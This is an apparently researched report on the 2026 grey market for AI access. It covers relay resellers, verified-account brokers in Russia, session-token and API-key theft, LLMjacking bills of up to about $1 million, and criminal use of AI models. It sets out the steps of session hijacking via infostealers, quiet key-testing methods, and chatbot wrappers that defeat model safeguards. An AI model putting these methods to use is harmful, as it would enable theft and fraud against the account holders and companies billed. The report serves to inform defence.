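|---|---|
| Operators can read and keep prompts | Certain for ordinary relays, because of how they work |
| Operators have a financial reason to keep them | A reasonable inference from the low prices |
| Operators sell them | Several Chinese developers told Qian so, but nobody has confirmed it |
| A company has trained a model on prompts bought from a relay | No documented case |

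Okta also describes the sale of prompts as a source of income, but it credits ChinaTalk, which published Qian's article, so it is not an independent source. Wu and colleagues did not test whether relays store conversations, and their method could not have detected it, because a relay can save a conversation and still return a perfect answer. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of asking Claude questions in order to copy it, which is different from harvesting other people's conversations.

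Researchers could look for some kinds of harvesting by putting a decoy password in a prompt and waiting for somebody to use it. A sale of training data would be much harder to catch, since the text might be mixed in with millions of other conversations.

### Accounts that were never as described

Some sellers cheat in simpler ways. The $40 "created" account that a seller offered Okta's researchers was a free trial of an AI video service. The seller supplied a username and password and falsely claimed that the account would become a paid membership when the trial ended. The customer would have paid $40 for something the company gives away. BreachForums, a well-known criminal forum, had already banned the seller.

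In Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, the identity check is often the obstacle for buyers. Scammers and middlemen were selling accounts that had already passed the check and offering to get customers' existing accounts through it, according to *Мошенники стали обещать россиянам доступ к Claude* ("Scammers Have Begun Promising Russians Access to Claude"; Белый, 2026), published in the newspaper Izvestia on 13 November. MWS AI, an AI company owned by the telecoms group MTS, counted thousands of such offers on Russian sites. The company sells AI services itself, so it has some interest in putting Russians off foreign ones.

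Sellers often did not tell buyers whose documents they had used, and did not guarantee that an account would pass a second check. Белый (2026), in *Код вне доступа* ("Code Out of Reach"), calls the accounts fake and warns that Russians are overpaying for logins that may not work. At least some are real accounts in a stranger's name, which can be nearly as bad for the buyer, because only the stranger can provide another selfie if Anthropic asks for one.

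In *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* ("Migrants from Building Sites Are Saving Russian IT. Without Them Claude Won't Open"), Antipov (2026) identifies some of these strangers as citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. Middlemen find them on building sites and at other workplaces, and use them to pass the check. The middlemen charge customers 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (roughly $45 to $55), more than the price of two months of a $20 monthly subscription.

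### What a guarantee covers

Google's analysts reported in September 2026 that some other sellers offered free replacements for banned accounts, and Okta found that sellers may provide customer support after a shutdown. Ведомости's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) ("Buyers of Grey-Market Access to Claude Have Brought Anthropic up to $2.3 Billion") describes middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts.

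A replacement guarantee helps when an account stops working, because the customer notices at once, but not when the customer unknowingly gets a weaker model on one request in four. *Real Money, Fake Models* compares this with what economists call a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. Sellers know the quality of what they sell but buyers do not, so buyers will not pay extra for quality, and honest sellers struggle to compete with those who cut it.

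Some resellers have responded by displaying "model verification passed" badges, and several websites now test relays for substitution. Both are of limited use, since a seller can design its own badge, and a relay that detects test requests can send them to the real model.

Operators may also cut off customers to protect their accounts. One relay in the October study disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused to answer a question on safety grounds. The operator gave no known reason, but may have feared that more such questions would get the relay's accounts banned.

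Buyers can tolerate a lot of fraud when prices are this low. Somebody who pays $7 for a month of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 from OpenAI, saves money if two purchases in five work. At the 97 per cent discount that Google's analysts found at the top of the range, one working purchase in 30 would be enough. These calculations leave out lost work and leaked prompts.

Cheap ChatGPT logins are therefore still the closest to a standard good, because buyers can see what they have bought and some sellers replace logins that fail. A million tokens of "Claude Opus 5" from one relay may be worth much less than a million from another, although the posted price per million makes relay tokens look more uniform than logins. The Russian accounts are the least standard, since each depends on whether a particular person is available and willing to show their face again.

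## Late 2026, theft from companies and what it costs them

In 2026, many of the stolen logins and keys behind relays belonged to companies. Their owners can lose far more than relay customers, who lose a few dollars and perhaps some work when they get the wrong model. Thieves mostly got in by copying an employee's session token, or by finding an API key or cloud credential that let them run up the company's bill.

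### How a thief takes over a session

A session token works like the wristband at a festival: the guards check tickets at the gate, and after that they look only at wrists. The theft goes as follows:

1. An employee logs in to an AI service with a password and a code from a phone. The service checks both and issues a session token, which the browser saves and sends with every later request.
2. Somebody runs an infected program on the same computer. Okta describes a machine in Israel whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV, with an infostealer inside.
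3. The infostealer copies the browser's saved passwords and session tokens and sends them to its operator. In 2024 Google began encrypting this data in a way meant to keep other programs out, but infostealer developers quickly found ways round it.
4. The operator sells the stealer log or gives it away. A buyer can search thousands of logs with a program that picks out the session tokens for AI services.
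5. The buyer loads the token into an "anti-detect" browser, which makes one computer look like another, and connects through a proxy so that the location does not look suspicious.
6. The service receives a valid session token and opens the employee's account.

The thief does not need to pass the second-factor check, because the employee already passed it in step 1. A stronger password or second factor would not help, since the service requires neither until the session ends.

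Some employees have connected their AI accounts to email, file storage or customer databases, and a stolen session may carry those permissions with it.

### What one free dump contained

In August, Okta examined 7 gigabytes of stealer logs from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. That is about 1.2 megabytes per computer, less than a typical phone photo, because passwords and tokens are short pieces of text.

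Okta counted several kinds of login data separately. An ordinary session token is usually a meaningless string that the service looks up in a database. A JSON Web Token (JWT) contains the information itself, such as who the user is, what they may do and when the token expires. A digital signature lets any of the service's servers check that nobody has altered the token.

The dump contained 44,791 different JWTs. Okta linked only 555 (1.2 per cent) to logins for AI services. Websites of every kind use JWTs, and not always for logins. Most of those in the dump were valid for between a few minutes and an hour, but browsers renew them with longer-lived refresh tokens, which malware can also steal.

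The 555 leave out most of the OpenAI sessions because OpenAI encrypts its login tokens. In a separate search, Okta found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them OpenAI's, so at least 1,469 came from OpenAI, compared with 561 session tokens from Anthropic. A thief cannot read an encrypted token but may be able to use it, because OpenAI's servers decrypt it. Altogether, 1,843 JWTs and encrypted tokens had not expired when the logs appeared on Telegram.

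About 18 per cent of all the JWTs also contained a readable name, phone number or email address. These details stay useful after the token expires, because a thief who knows which service somebody uses can write a more convincing phishing message.

Single sign-on, where one login opens many services, makes the rest of Okta's data hard to interpret:

| Who issued the session token | Found | Not yet expired |
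|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon | 12,669 | 11,230 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 |
| Gamma, Notion, Character.ai, Cursor, Poe and Pika | 368 | 299 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon account for 93 per cent of these tokens and 96 per cent of the unexpired ones. Many of their users may never use AI, so the other two rows, with 929 tokens, 463 of them unexpired, are a better count of AI logins. Even those rows include Notion, which many people use only for notes.

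A count of AI tokens can also miss access through single sign-on, where one work login may open a dozen services, including the company's AI tools and its cloud account. Flare (2026) analysed 18.7 million stealer logs from 2025 and found credentials for company sign-on systems in 2.05 million, or about 11 per cent. For a thief who wants to run up a large AI bill, one of these company logins may be worth more than a stolen ChatGPT login.

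### SOCRadar's 80,000 organisations

In September 2026, SOCRadar reported that AI logins from more than 80,000 organisations were in stealer logs. According to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* ("ChatGPT Has Become a Corporate Leak"), SOCRadar collected more than a million infostealer records connected with AI services and searched them for company domains, the part of a work email address after the @ sign. It then examined 482 large companies more closely.

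The 80,000 are domains, and SOCRadar does not claim that each one belongs to a hacked company. A company can be listed because one employee used a work email address to sign up for ChatGPT on an infected home computer. Some companies also own several domains.

The 482 companies in the closer look had 5,434 records between them, tied to about 1,500 work addresses. That is an average of about 11 records and three employees per company. These are large companies, so three people is a small share of the staff, but one of them could be the developer who manages the cloud account.

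Of the companies, 295 had appeared in logs within the previous 90 days. OpenAI logins were found at 358 companies and made up about 90 per cent of the records. SOCRadar attributes this to ChatGPT's popularity and to employees who open work accounts without telling their employer. Like Group-IB's counts in 2023, these figures reflect the popularity of each service more than thieves' preferences.

A third company, SpyCloud (2026), counts 6.2 million stolen credentials and login cookies (small files in which browsers keep session tokens) for AI tools, and 8.6 billion stolen cookies of all kinds. Even if all 6.2 million were cookies, they would be less than 0.1% of the 8.6 billion.

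### How API keys leak

Stolen API keys and cloud credentials are more dangerous to a company than a stolen session, because the bill can keep growing. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has studied this kind of theft, which it calls "token jacking". The name is a little confusing, because "token" can mean either the stolen key or the units of text the company is billed for.

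Many keys leak through carelessness. A programmer pastes one into code while testing, then uploads the code to a public site or leaves it in a shared folder that anyone can open. Infostealers now look for keys too. According to IT Brief Australia, Google found that some infostealer operators had moved beyond browser data to the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. The 24 working keys in Okta's dump were for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

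Other thieves put malware in the software that programmers install. Most programs use ready-made packages from public libraries such as npm, which holds JavaScript code, and malware in a package can steal keys from everyone who installs it. Some of this malware also copies itself into the packages that its victims publish, and so spreads to others. Unit 42 names two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, and warns that the credentials stolen in them could supply relay services for years.

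That seems too pessimistic, at least for AI keys, because Fishbein found that nearly all the AI keys in old public files had stopped working. It is more plausible for other kinds of credentials. In GitGuardian's test, most of these still worked after four years, and some of those may give access to cloud accounts that can run AI models.

At least one group that poisons packages, known to Google as UNC6780, has been attacking npm and two other software libraries since March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

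Criminals also target people looking for AI tools. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) describes fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads that steal company credentials and browser sessions. The security company ANY.RUN, which runs suspicious files on isolated machines, based this finding on 1,258 submissions. Several people may submit the same file, and some will have recognised the download as fake, so the number of victims could be much higher or lower than 1,258.

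Thieves can also attack the gateway through which a larger company sends its AI requests. The gateway stores the real provider keys and gives each employee or program a "virtual" key with limited powers. Google found attackers using a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to turn a virtual key into an administrator key. Microsoft (2026) describes intruders who tried to intercept provider credentials as a company added them to its AI software. A gateway keeps provider keys off employees' laptops, but an intruder who takes control of it may get all the keys at once.

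A developer's account with administrator powers is even more useful to a thief, who can use it to create new keys, switch on expensive models and turn off the alerts. The thief can also remove the spending limit, so the limit offers little protection against this kind of theft.

### How thieves test a key

A thief who has collected a thousand keys needs to find out which ones work, preferably without alerting the owners. In 2024, the intruders Brucato studied sent requests that were bound to fail and used the error messages to tell which keys worked. One group in Google's later investigations sent real requests but limited the answer to a single token, about one short word. If an answer comes back, the key works and the account can run that model.

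Such a request costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so it barely shows on a bill and is unlikely to trigger an alert for heavy use. The pattern of requests is easier to spot, because ordinary users seldom ask one model after another for one-word answers.

Once criminals confirm that a key works, they can start reselling access almost immediately. In some of Unit 42's cases, they had added exposed credentials to a relay service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. A company that checks its bill monthly, or even daily, would be too late to prevent much of the loss.

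### Prices doubled, and discounts reached 97 per cent

In September 2026, Google reported that average marketplace prices for AI accounts had more than doubled since the start of the year. Demand for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin had also risen sharply. That same month, the *Financial Times* interview that 龙 summarises mentioned discounts of up to 97 per cent. There are several ways in which both reports can be true, although it seems odd for accounts to double in price and still be almost free.

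The simplest explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a seller charged $3 in January for a month of a $200 plan, and $6 in September. The price doubled, but because it started so low, the discount fell only from 98.5 to 97 per cent.

The two figures also measure different things. One is an average over many accounts, while "up to 97 per cent" applies only to the cheapest offer. Most buyers may have paid much more.

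The average price can also rise without any seller raising prices. In an invented example, a market sells 90 basic accounts at $7 and 10 advanced coding accounts at $60, for an average of $12.30. If it later sells 67 basic accounts and 33 advanced ones at the same prices, the average rises to $24.49, almost double.

Such a change probably explains at least part of the rise. Kasada's figures suggest that shared ChatGPT accounts cost about the same in the spring as in December. Google, however, singled out Claude, Gemini and coding tools, some of which have far more expensive plans.

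Resale prices also depend on official prices, which Okta says providers have been raising to recover their investment. A reseller who always charges 10 per cent of the official price will charge more when that price goes up. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* repeats the report of a doubling but gives no dollar prices, so it is hard to tell how much of it each explanation accounts for.

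### The Mandiant cases

The best evidence of what these thefts cost companies is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November. It draws on attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during the year. The victims were finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

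Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the attackers. The daily charges exceeded the $100,000 that Sysdig had calculated in 2024 as the most LLMjacking could cost a victim in a day.

Some victims were billed for AI services they had never used. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several incidents the attackers activated the services themselves. A retailer that rents only storage from a cloud company could therefore receive a very large AI bill, and would have little reason to watch for one.

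John Hultquist, the Google analyst whom the *Financial Times* interviewed, said that companies that have just begun using AI expect their computing use to jump, so they may mistake an intruder's use for part of the launch.

The attackers got in and spent the money in various ways:

- A group that Google calls UNC6993 found a badly configured key for a service account, which is a login meant for a program. It quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.
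- The same group set up a fake page for joining a community of AI users. Visitors pasted in data that contained a working access token, which let the group past their passwords and second factors without any malware.
- Another attacker registered a web address that resembled one of the victim's internal machines. The attacker used it to send the company's AI access to a resale service, whose customers then used up the company's quotas.
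- One attacker created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, to get round limits on how fast any one account may send requests. This attacker also watched the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing, perhaps to judge how soon somebody would notice.

Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, mentions another method, from October. The attackers connected their own cloud projects to the victims' billing accounts, which let them work in those projects while the victims paid.

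Some intruders want computing power as well as access to AI models. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes one who used a leaked credential for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to get into a company's cloud account. The intruder switched on AI services there, then tried to get more of the specialised chips that run AI models.

Google compares LLMjacking with cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking drains money slowly, whereas LLMjacking can run up a huge bill in hours. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking from now on.

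Google chose which cases to describe, and large bills make better examples than small ones. As Duggan points out, Google gives no number of victims or incidents and no total loss. A company can use the figures to see how bad an attack can get, but not to estimate the average cost of an attack or how likely one is.

### Jet Night and the $2 call

Google found that criminals divide the work. Some break into companies, and others run "LLM Mixers", Google's term for relay services that pool and resell stolen access. One of these, Jet Night, sold an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month.

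Google links Jet Night to the largest case in its study. Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that one of the criminals who supplied the service with stolen keys sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a Million Requests in 8 Hours"), also links the charges to Jet Night.

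If all the charges came from those calls, each cost slightly less than $2. That is a lot for one request:

| Source | Cost per call |
|---|---|
| The Jet Night case, if the eight hours produced the whole bill | Just under $2 |
| The proxy that Sysdig studied in early 2025 | 16 to 37 cents |
| Unit 42's description of busy relays, taking 20 million calls and $200,000 a day | 1 cent |

The last row is an example, because Unit 42 gives its figures only as "tens of millions" of calls a day and "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in fees.

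An average of $2 per request is possible. At $5 to $30 per million tokens, the range eSentire gave for OpenAI's models in 2024, $2 would buy between 67,000 and 400,000 tokens. A coding assistant can use that many if it resends a long conversation and a large program with every request. Sysdig's proxy averaged about 17,000 tokens per prompt, but most of its users probably wanted conversation, which takes much less text than coding.

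The bill may instead have built up over a longer period, with the eight hours only its busiest part. Google's summary slightly supports this. In it, Google describes the worst cases as "more than $100,000 in a single day", which would be oddly low if one victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours. It is safest to treat $2 as the maximum average cost of a call.

The $60 plan makes no sense for a seller who pays for the calls, even at a much lower cost per call. A customer would use up the fee in 30 calls at $2 each, or in 300 calls at 20 cents each, and a busy coding assistant can make that many in a day. Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 customers, each paying for one month, to cover nearly $1 million in charges.

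Jet Night probably had far fewer people than that using the victim's keys. Half a million calls in eight hours is about 17 a second. If each customer's software made one call every ten seconds, fewer than 200 customers could have produced all the traffic, and together they would have paid Jet Night less than $12,000 for the month. The ten-second interval is a guess, but the estimate suggests how little a thief may earn from a very large loss.

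Google believes that Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys, because comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. The price gap alone is weak evidence, because Jet Night's discount was 40 to 76 per cent, while the Chinese relays in Qian's account typically offered 86 per cent, some of them using shared subscriptions and free credit. The stolen keys that Google traced to the service are much better evidence. Jet Night also announced several outages to its customers on Telegram, which Google thinks probably happened when victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys.

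The offer of "unlimited" use matters as much as the price. Unlike a provider, an operator with stolen keys pays nothing for the computing and has no reason to limit customers' use until the keys stop working. The victim's bill can therefore grow as fast as the customers' software can send requests.

### How many million-dollar losses

Okta and Kirk, who works for Okta, mention an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before the fraud was "discovered and contained". Unit 42 describes nearly a million dollars in charges "before discovery and containment". The wording is so similar that Okta was probably citing Unit 42's case, which would make these a single loss.

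The losses that Google and Unit 42 describe seem more likely to be separate, because a company under attack normally hires one firm to investigate, and Unit 42 competes with Google's Mandiant. They could still be the same loss, since none of the companies names the victim. Google also refers to "some organizations" reaching $1 million, which would mean it has seen more than one such case.

| Victim | Charges | Period | Source |
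|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation whose keys supplied Jet Night | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours, or longer | Google |
| Organisation whose exposed credentials went into a relay | Nearly $1 million | Not stated | Unit 42, and probably Okta |
| Non-profit that evaluates AI models | About $600,000 | Three weeks | Okta and Duggan |
| Organisation attacked by UNC6993 | More than $100,000 | "Quickly" | Google |
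| Software architect | $25,000 | One month's bill | Okta |

The non-profit lost an average of about $29,000 a day for three weeks, or about $600,000 in total. The daily loss was less than a third of Google's worst daily figure, but a small organisation may find it harder to survive losing $600,000 than a large retailer would find losing $1 million.

The charges of nearly $1 million in each case are at the providers' official prices, and the victims may not have paid all of them. None of the reports gives the amount finally paid. Unit 42 says that organisations have very little chance of getting their money back, but Anthropic refunded charges that it judged unauthorised after thieves took over Claude sessions in August. When a provider cancels a bill, it loses the cost of the computing, which is presumably lower than the price it charges.

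## 2025 and 2026, what the bought access is used for

Criminals buy email accounts to commit other crimes, such as sending spam, which makes those accounts part of the cybercrime supply chain. Flare's survey and Kasada's sales counts show that AI accounts sell in the same places, but not what the buyers do with them. Those buyers may not be planning further crimes, since the marketplaces Kasada counted also sell fast-food accounts, at about $2 each, presumably to people who want a cheap meal.

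Proving that AI accounts belong in the chain would require connecting a bought account to a particular crime, and few people can see both. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, describes a May attack in which an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out one action after another, reached a company's internal database in four steps. Sysdig could follow the agent's actions but could not see the model, which was running elsewhere. An AI provider can read the requests sent to its model, but an account bought from a shop may look much like one that its user opened.

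### Attacks that used stolen access

The clearest case became public on 30 November 2026. *React2Keys*, by the security company CloudSEK, describes an automated campaign of the same name against websites whose owners had not fixed a year-old flaw. The attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) identifies these victims as servers rather than companies and dates the main run to 9–19 November.

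IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) summarises research by CloudSEK, which recovered the attacker's own files, including a log of stolen data with 1.9 million lines. These files are much better evidence than an advertisement. The attacker tested stolen AI keys against about ten providers, took login tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran requests on the victims' subscriptions. If a stolen AWS account did not yet have permission to use Claude, a script applied for it in the victim's name.

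The attacker also used stolen cloud accounts to look for more victims. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports that the victims paid for most of the campaign. The purpose of the AI requests is less clear. They may have helped to run the attack or improve its tools, or only checked that the tokens worked. The attacker stole this access instead of buying it, so the case shows that criminals have a use for other people's AI accounts, but not that they need shops to get them.

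An attack in October shows how quickly thieves now look for AI access. Somebody put credential-stealing malware into a version of LiteLLM, the gateway program that also featured in Google's investigations. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the infected version was available for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS logins could reach. A thief would do this before either using or selling the access.

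### A scanner that runs on stolen keys

The best evidence linking the market to later crimes comes from Bitsight, a security company that followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program one seller offered there that uses an AI agent to search other people's computers for weaknesses. The buyer provides stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a spending limit and a list of targets. The seller provides no model, so the keys' owners pay for the scans.

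The people using these keys are spending somebody else's money, so the spending limit is presumably meant to keep the use of each key low enough that the owner doesn't notice.

The program is useful only to somebody who already has stolen keys or knows where to get them. Bitsight predicts that criminals will start selling keys specifically for tools like this.

The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify the number. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. That depends on what the findings are, since security scanners often report minor faults that nobody could use to break in. The claim does not show that anyone got into any of the machines.

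A stolen key does not switch off a model's safeguards, although Pogorelec also writes that the arrangement gets round the provider's safety training. It does shift the consequences to the victim. If the provider notices the scans, it will block the victim's key, and the buyer can carry on with another.

### Criminals whose accounts could have come from anywhere

Buyers are rarely visible. Paubox, an email-security company, summarises research from the first half of 2026 in which a user of a Russian-language criminal forum was buying Claude session tokens in bulk. One person has little use for that many sessions, so the buyer was probably a reseller, somebody who wanted the saved conversations, or a hacking group that, like UNC5673, has its own pool of accounts.

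Other investigations show criminals using AI but do not link that use to bought access. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a credential thieves' server that held more than 13,000 files. The operator used Claude Code every day to fix problems and improve the software that collected the credentials. An ordinary subscription would have been enough for this.

Ahmed (2026), in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*, reports a larger case that the security company Gambit Security uncovered. "Open-source" describes the agents, which are programs that can usually work with either a commercial model or a free one, so we can't tell from the word whether the thieves needed an AI account.

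### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The largest study of what criminals do with a mainstream AI service comes from Anthropic, the provider of Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done with Claude and matched it to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, which produced 13,873 matches and a median of 16 methods per account.

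| What the user got help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a computer's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. Only 54 users got help with moving through a network, which normally happens after a break-in.

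The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up scores for the threat the user poses, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible harm. They added the three scores rather than multiplying them so that a zero in one would not make the total zero. Somebody who built working malware would still get a high score even if Anthropic knew of no victim.

The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic concludes that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though it acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The percentages also cover only the banned accounts that the researchers had enough detail about, which may be more serious cases than the rest.

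The study classifies the accounts by activity and risk, not by how their users got them. The only indirect clue is that four-fifths of the users, or about 666, misused Claude Code, which normally requires a paid plan or API credit. So somebody was probably paying for most of these accounts, and criminals evidently want paid AI. But the money could have come from the criminal, the victim of a theft, or a reseller with a stolen card.

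Account pools make the count harder to interpret because the study treats each account as one person. If a banned account belonged to a relay service, its record could include requests from dozens of customers, while a hacker with ten accounts could be counted as ten people.

Anthropic could probably answer much of this question itself, because it can see payment details and whether an account suddenly moved to another country or began sharing a network address with hundreds of others. Counting how many of the 832 accounts showed such signs would provide better evidence than advertisements do. The count would cover only Claude, though, and most of the AI accounts that Kasada saw sold were for ChatGPT.

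### Routine work and unproven claims

Several security companies take a more reserved view of what criminals do with AI. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals mostly use it to speed up ordinary work, such as writing phishing messages, translating, researching targets, fixing code and sorting through stolen files, and that they have taken up fully autonomous hacking less than people expected. At the end of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had similarly reported productivity gains in target research, social engineering and malware development.

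According to Paubox's summary, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches also found little that was new. Most of the malware that criminals built with AI used well-known methods, for which a median of 55 existing examples did the same job. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of observations involved less common techniques. However, Anthropic supplied some of the report's data, so its findings are not fully independent of the study of 832 accounts.

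Rapid7 says that free tools and stolen access to mainstream services "often remain the default" at the cheap end of the market. It shows screenshots of accounts for sale but does not count users, so its support for the supply-chain claim is not strong. Its list of uses for a stolen account mostly describes what criminals could do with one, rather than what they have done.

Sophos is more doubtful, reporting that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. It had not validated what sellers claimed about their AI malware. Forum users asked one another for help with basic set-up, and some criminals advertised for people who could write prompts for them. Others were sceptical of AI or worried that it would take their work. But the examples Sophos dated come from the first four months of 2026, and criminals may well have become more competent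 by the time of the React2Keys campaign in November.

Kasada argues that AI has changed how criminals work, but not who they are or why they do it. It estimates that 94 per cent of the bot operators it can classify rent their tools instead of building them, so paying for a stolen ChatGPT account would be similar to what they already do.

Kasada's evidence that the criminal population has not grown is weaker. Its count of active sellers stayed at about 6,000, but that is a poor measure of the number of buyers. Kasada also estimates that a newcomer can set up in the bot trade for $400 to $500, so the population would be able to grow fairly easily.

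Counts of forum posts do not settle the disagreement either. Flashpoint's *Navigating AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports more than 22 million posts about AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026, and discussion of AI grew by 45 per cent on the forums that Bitsight followed. But mentions of ransomware on those forums fell by 49 per cent, while Flashpoint counted 45 per cent more ransomware victims in the first half of the year than in the previous period. The two companies used different sources and slightly different dates, and some ransomware talk may have moved from Bitsight's forums to private channels. Still, discussion of a crime can clearly fall while the crime itself increases, so more discussion of AI does not have to mean more use.

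### Buyers who just want the AI

Many buyers may plan no further crime and only want a discount or a way around a country block, like many of the Chinese developers who use relay services and the Russians who pay middlemen for verified Claude accounts.

The best direct evidence of what people do with stolen access comes from prompts Sysdig captured in 2024. Most were role-play, and at most about one in twenty were for crime. But that sample missed the more careful thieves, and it predates the coding assistant that most of Anthropic's banned users relied on. A similar sample from 2026 would probably contain much more programming, both honest and criminal.

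The sellers on eSentire's price list offered a year of ChatGPT Plus and 15 months of Google AI Pro. A phisher who expects a ban within weeks would have no reason to pay for that much time, so at least some of the sellers must have expected customers who planned to use an account quietly for a long time.

Even if criminals were a small minority of buyers, they could do a lot of damage. If 1 per cent of the 14,000 accounts that Kasada counted in the second quarter went to people planning further crimes, those people would have 140 accounts. CloudSEK attributes all of React2Keys to a single attacker. Honest customers may also help the criminals, because their money keeps the relays in business and their requests make the criminal ones harder to pick out.

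### Criminal chatbots

Several services advertise chatbots built for crime, which criminals can use instead of buying a mainstream account. One, MessiahGPT, offers 50 free questions and then charges at least $8 a month in cryptocurrency. Its operator promises help with ransomware, phishing and fraud, and says the model was built from scratch, partly with dark-web archives, and has had no safety training.

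Paubox reports that researchers found the service online but could not verify any of these claims. The claim about the model is hard to believe. Even if building a model that could compete with ChatGPT cost only $1 million, which is probably far too low, the operator would need to sell 125,000 months of access at $8 each to recover that.

According to Rapid7, most such services are more likely to be "wrappers", which add instructions meant to defeat a model's safeguards and pass the customer's question to a model that somebody else built. Recent versions of WormGPT, the best-known brand, often used Grok, a commercial model, or Mixtral, which anyone can download.

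A wrapper around a commercial model needs an account or API key, which the provider can block. Some operators of criminal chatbots may therefore buy from the trade in AI access as well as compete with it.

Customers also have to trust the operator. A breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. Using someone else's ChatGPT account would have better protected the identity of anyone who joined WormGPT to avoid being identified by OpenAI.

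### Open-weight models and hijacked servers

Open-weight models, such as GLM and DeepSeek, are a more serious alternative. Anyone can download one and run it on a rented server, where no provider reads the requests or bans the user. A skilled user can also remove much of the safety training. Bitsight found that mentions of these models rose sharply and that skilled criminals were moving towards them. On Chinese- and Russian-language forums, users now rank models by how readily they comply with requests.

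Criminals pay for access even to models they could download for free, because running a large model requires expensive chips. One reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, 95 per cent below the official price of $1.12.

Attackers can also avoid the cost by using somebody else's server. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig's researchers watched an unknown person run an attack tool on an Ollama server that had no password. The tool gave the model jobs including looking for weaknesses, planning how to exploit them and picking passwords out of stolen files. It sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could see most of its design. The person worked for about eight and a half hours, adding new functions to the tool, and returned two days later.

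All the targets were practice systems, and Clark says that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was illegal. The case is still good evidence of substitution. The tool requested seven models by name from the server, including three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama does not supply. Its developer had apparently designed it to work with paid APIs as well, then switched it to a server that cost nothing.

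Clark cites a count of about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. Many are probably too weak to run the largest models, but three of the four open-weight models the tool requested were small enough to run on a good home computer.

### Why mainstream accounts still sell

| Option | Example of the price | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream account from a reseller | $7 for a month of shared ChatGPT Plus | A strong model that needs no set-up | Safeguards and bans |
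| Criminal chatbot | $8 a month for MessiahGPT | A promise never to refuse | Unknown quality, and an operator who may leak customers' details |
| Open-weight model through a reseller | $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM | Fewer refusals | The reseller can read the requests |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The rent | No provider that can read requests or ban the user | Expensive for large models, and requires some skill |
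| Open-weight model on a hijacked server | Nothing | No bill and no provider | Often a small model, and the owner may shut it off |

Criminal chatbots are no cheaper than a shared ChatGPT account, which runs on a model that OpenAI maintains and improves. Claude Code also includes tools for editing files and running programs, which a criminal would otherwise have to connect to an open-weight model.

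The main weakness of a mainstream account for criminals is that the model may refuse to help, but this matters less for the routine work that Rapid7 describes. A model has no obvious reason to refuse to translate a polite letter about an unpaid invoice or fix an error in a program, and it often cannot detect that the letter is part of a fraud.

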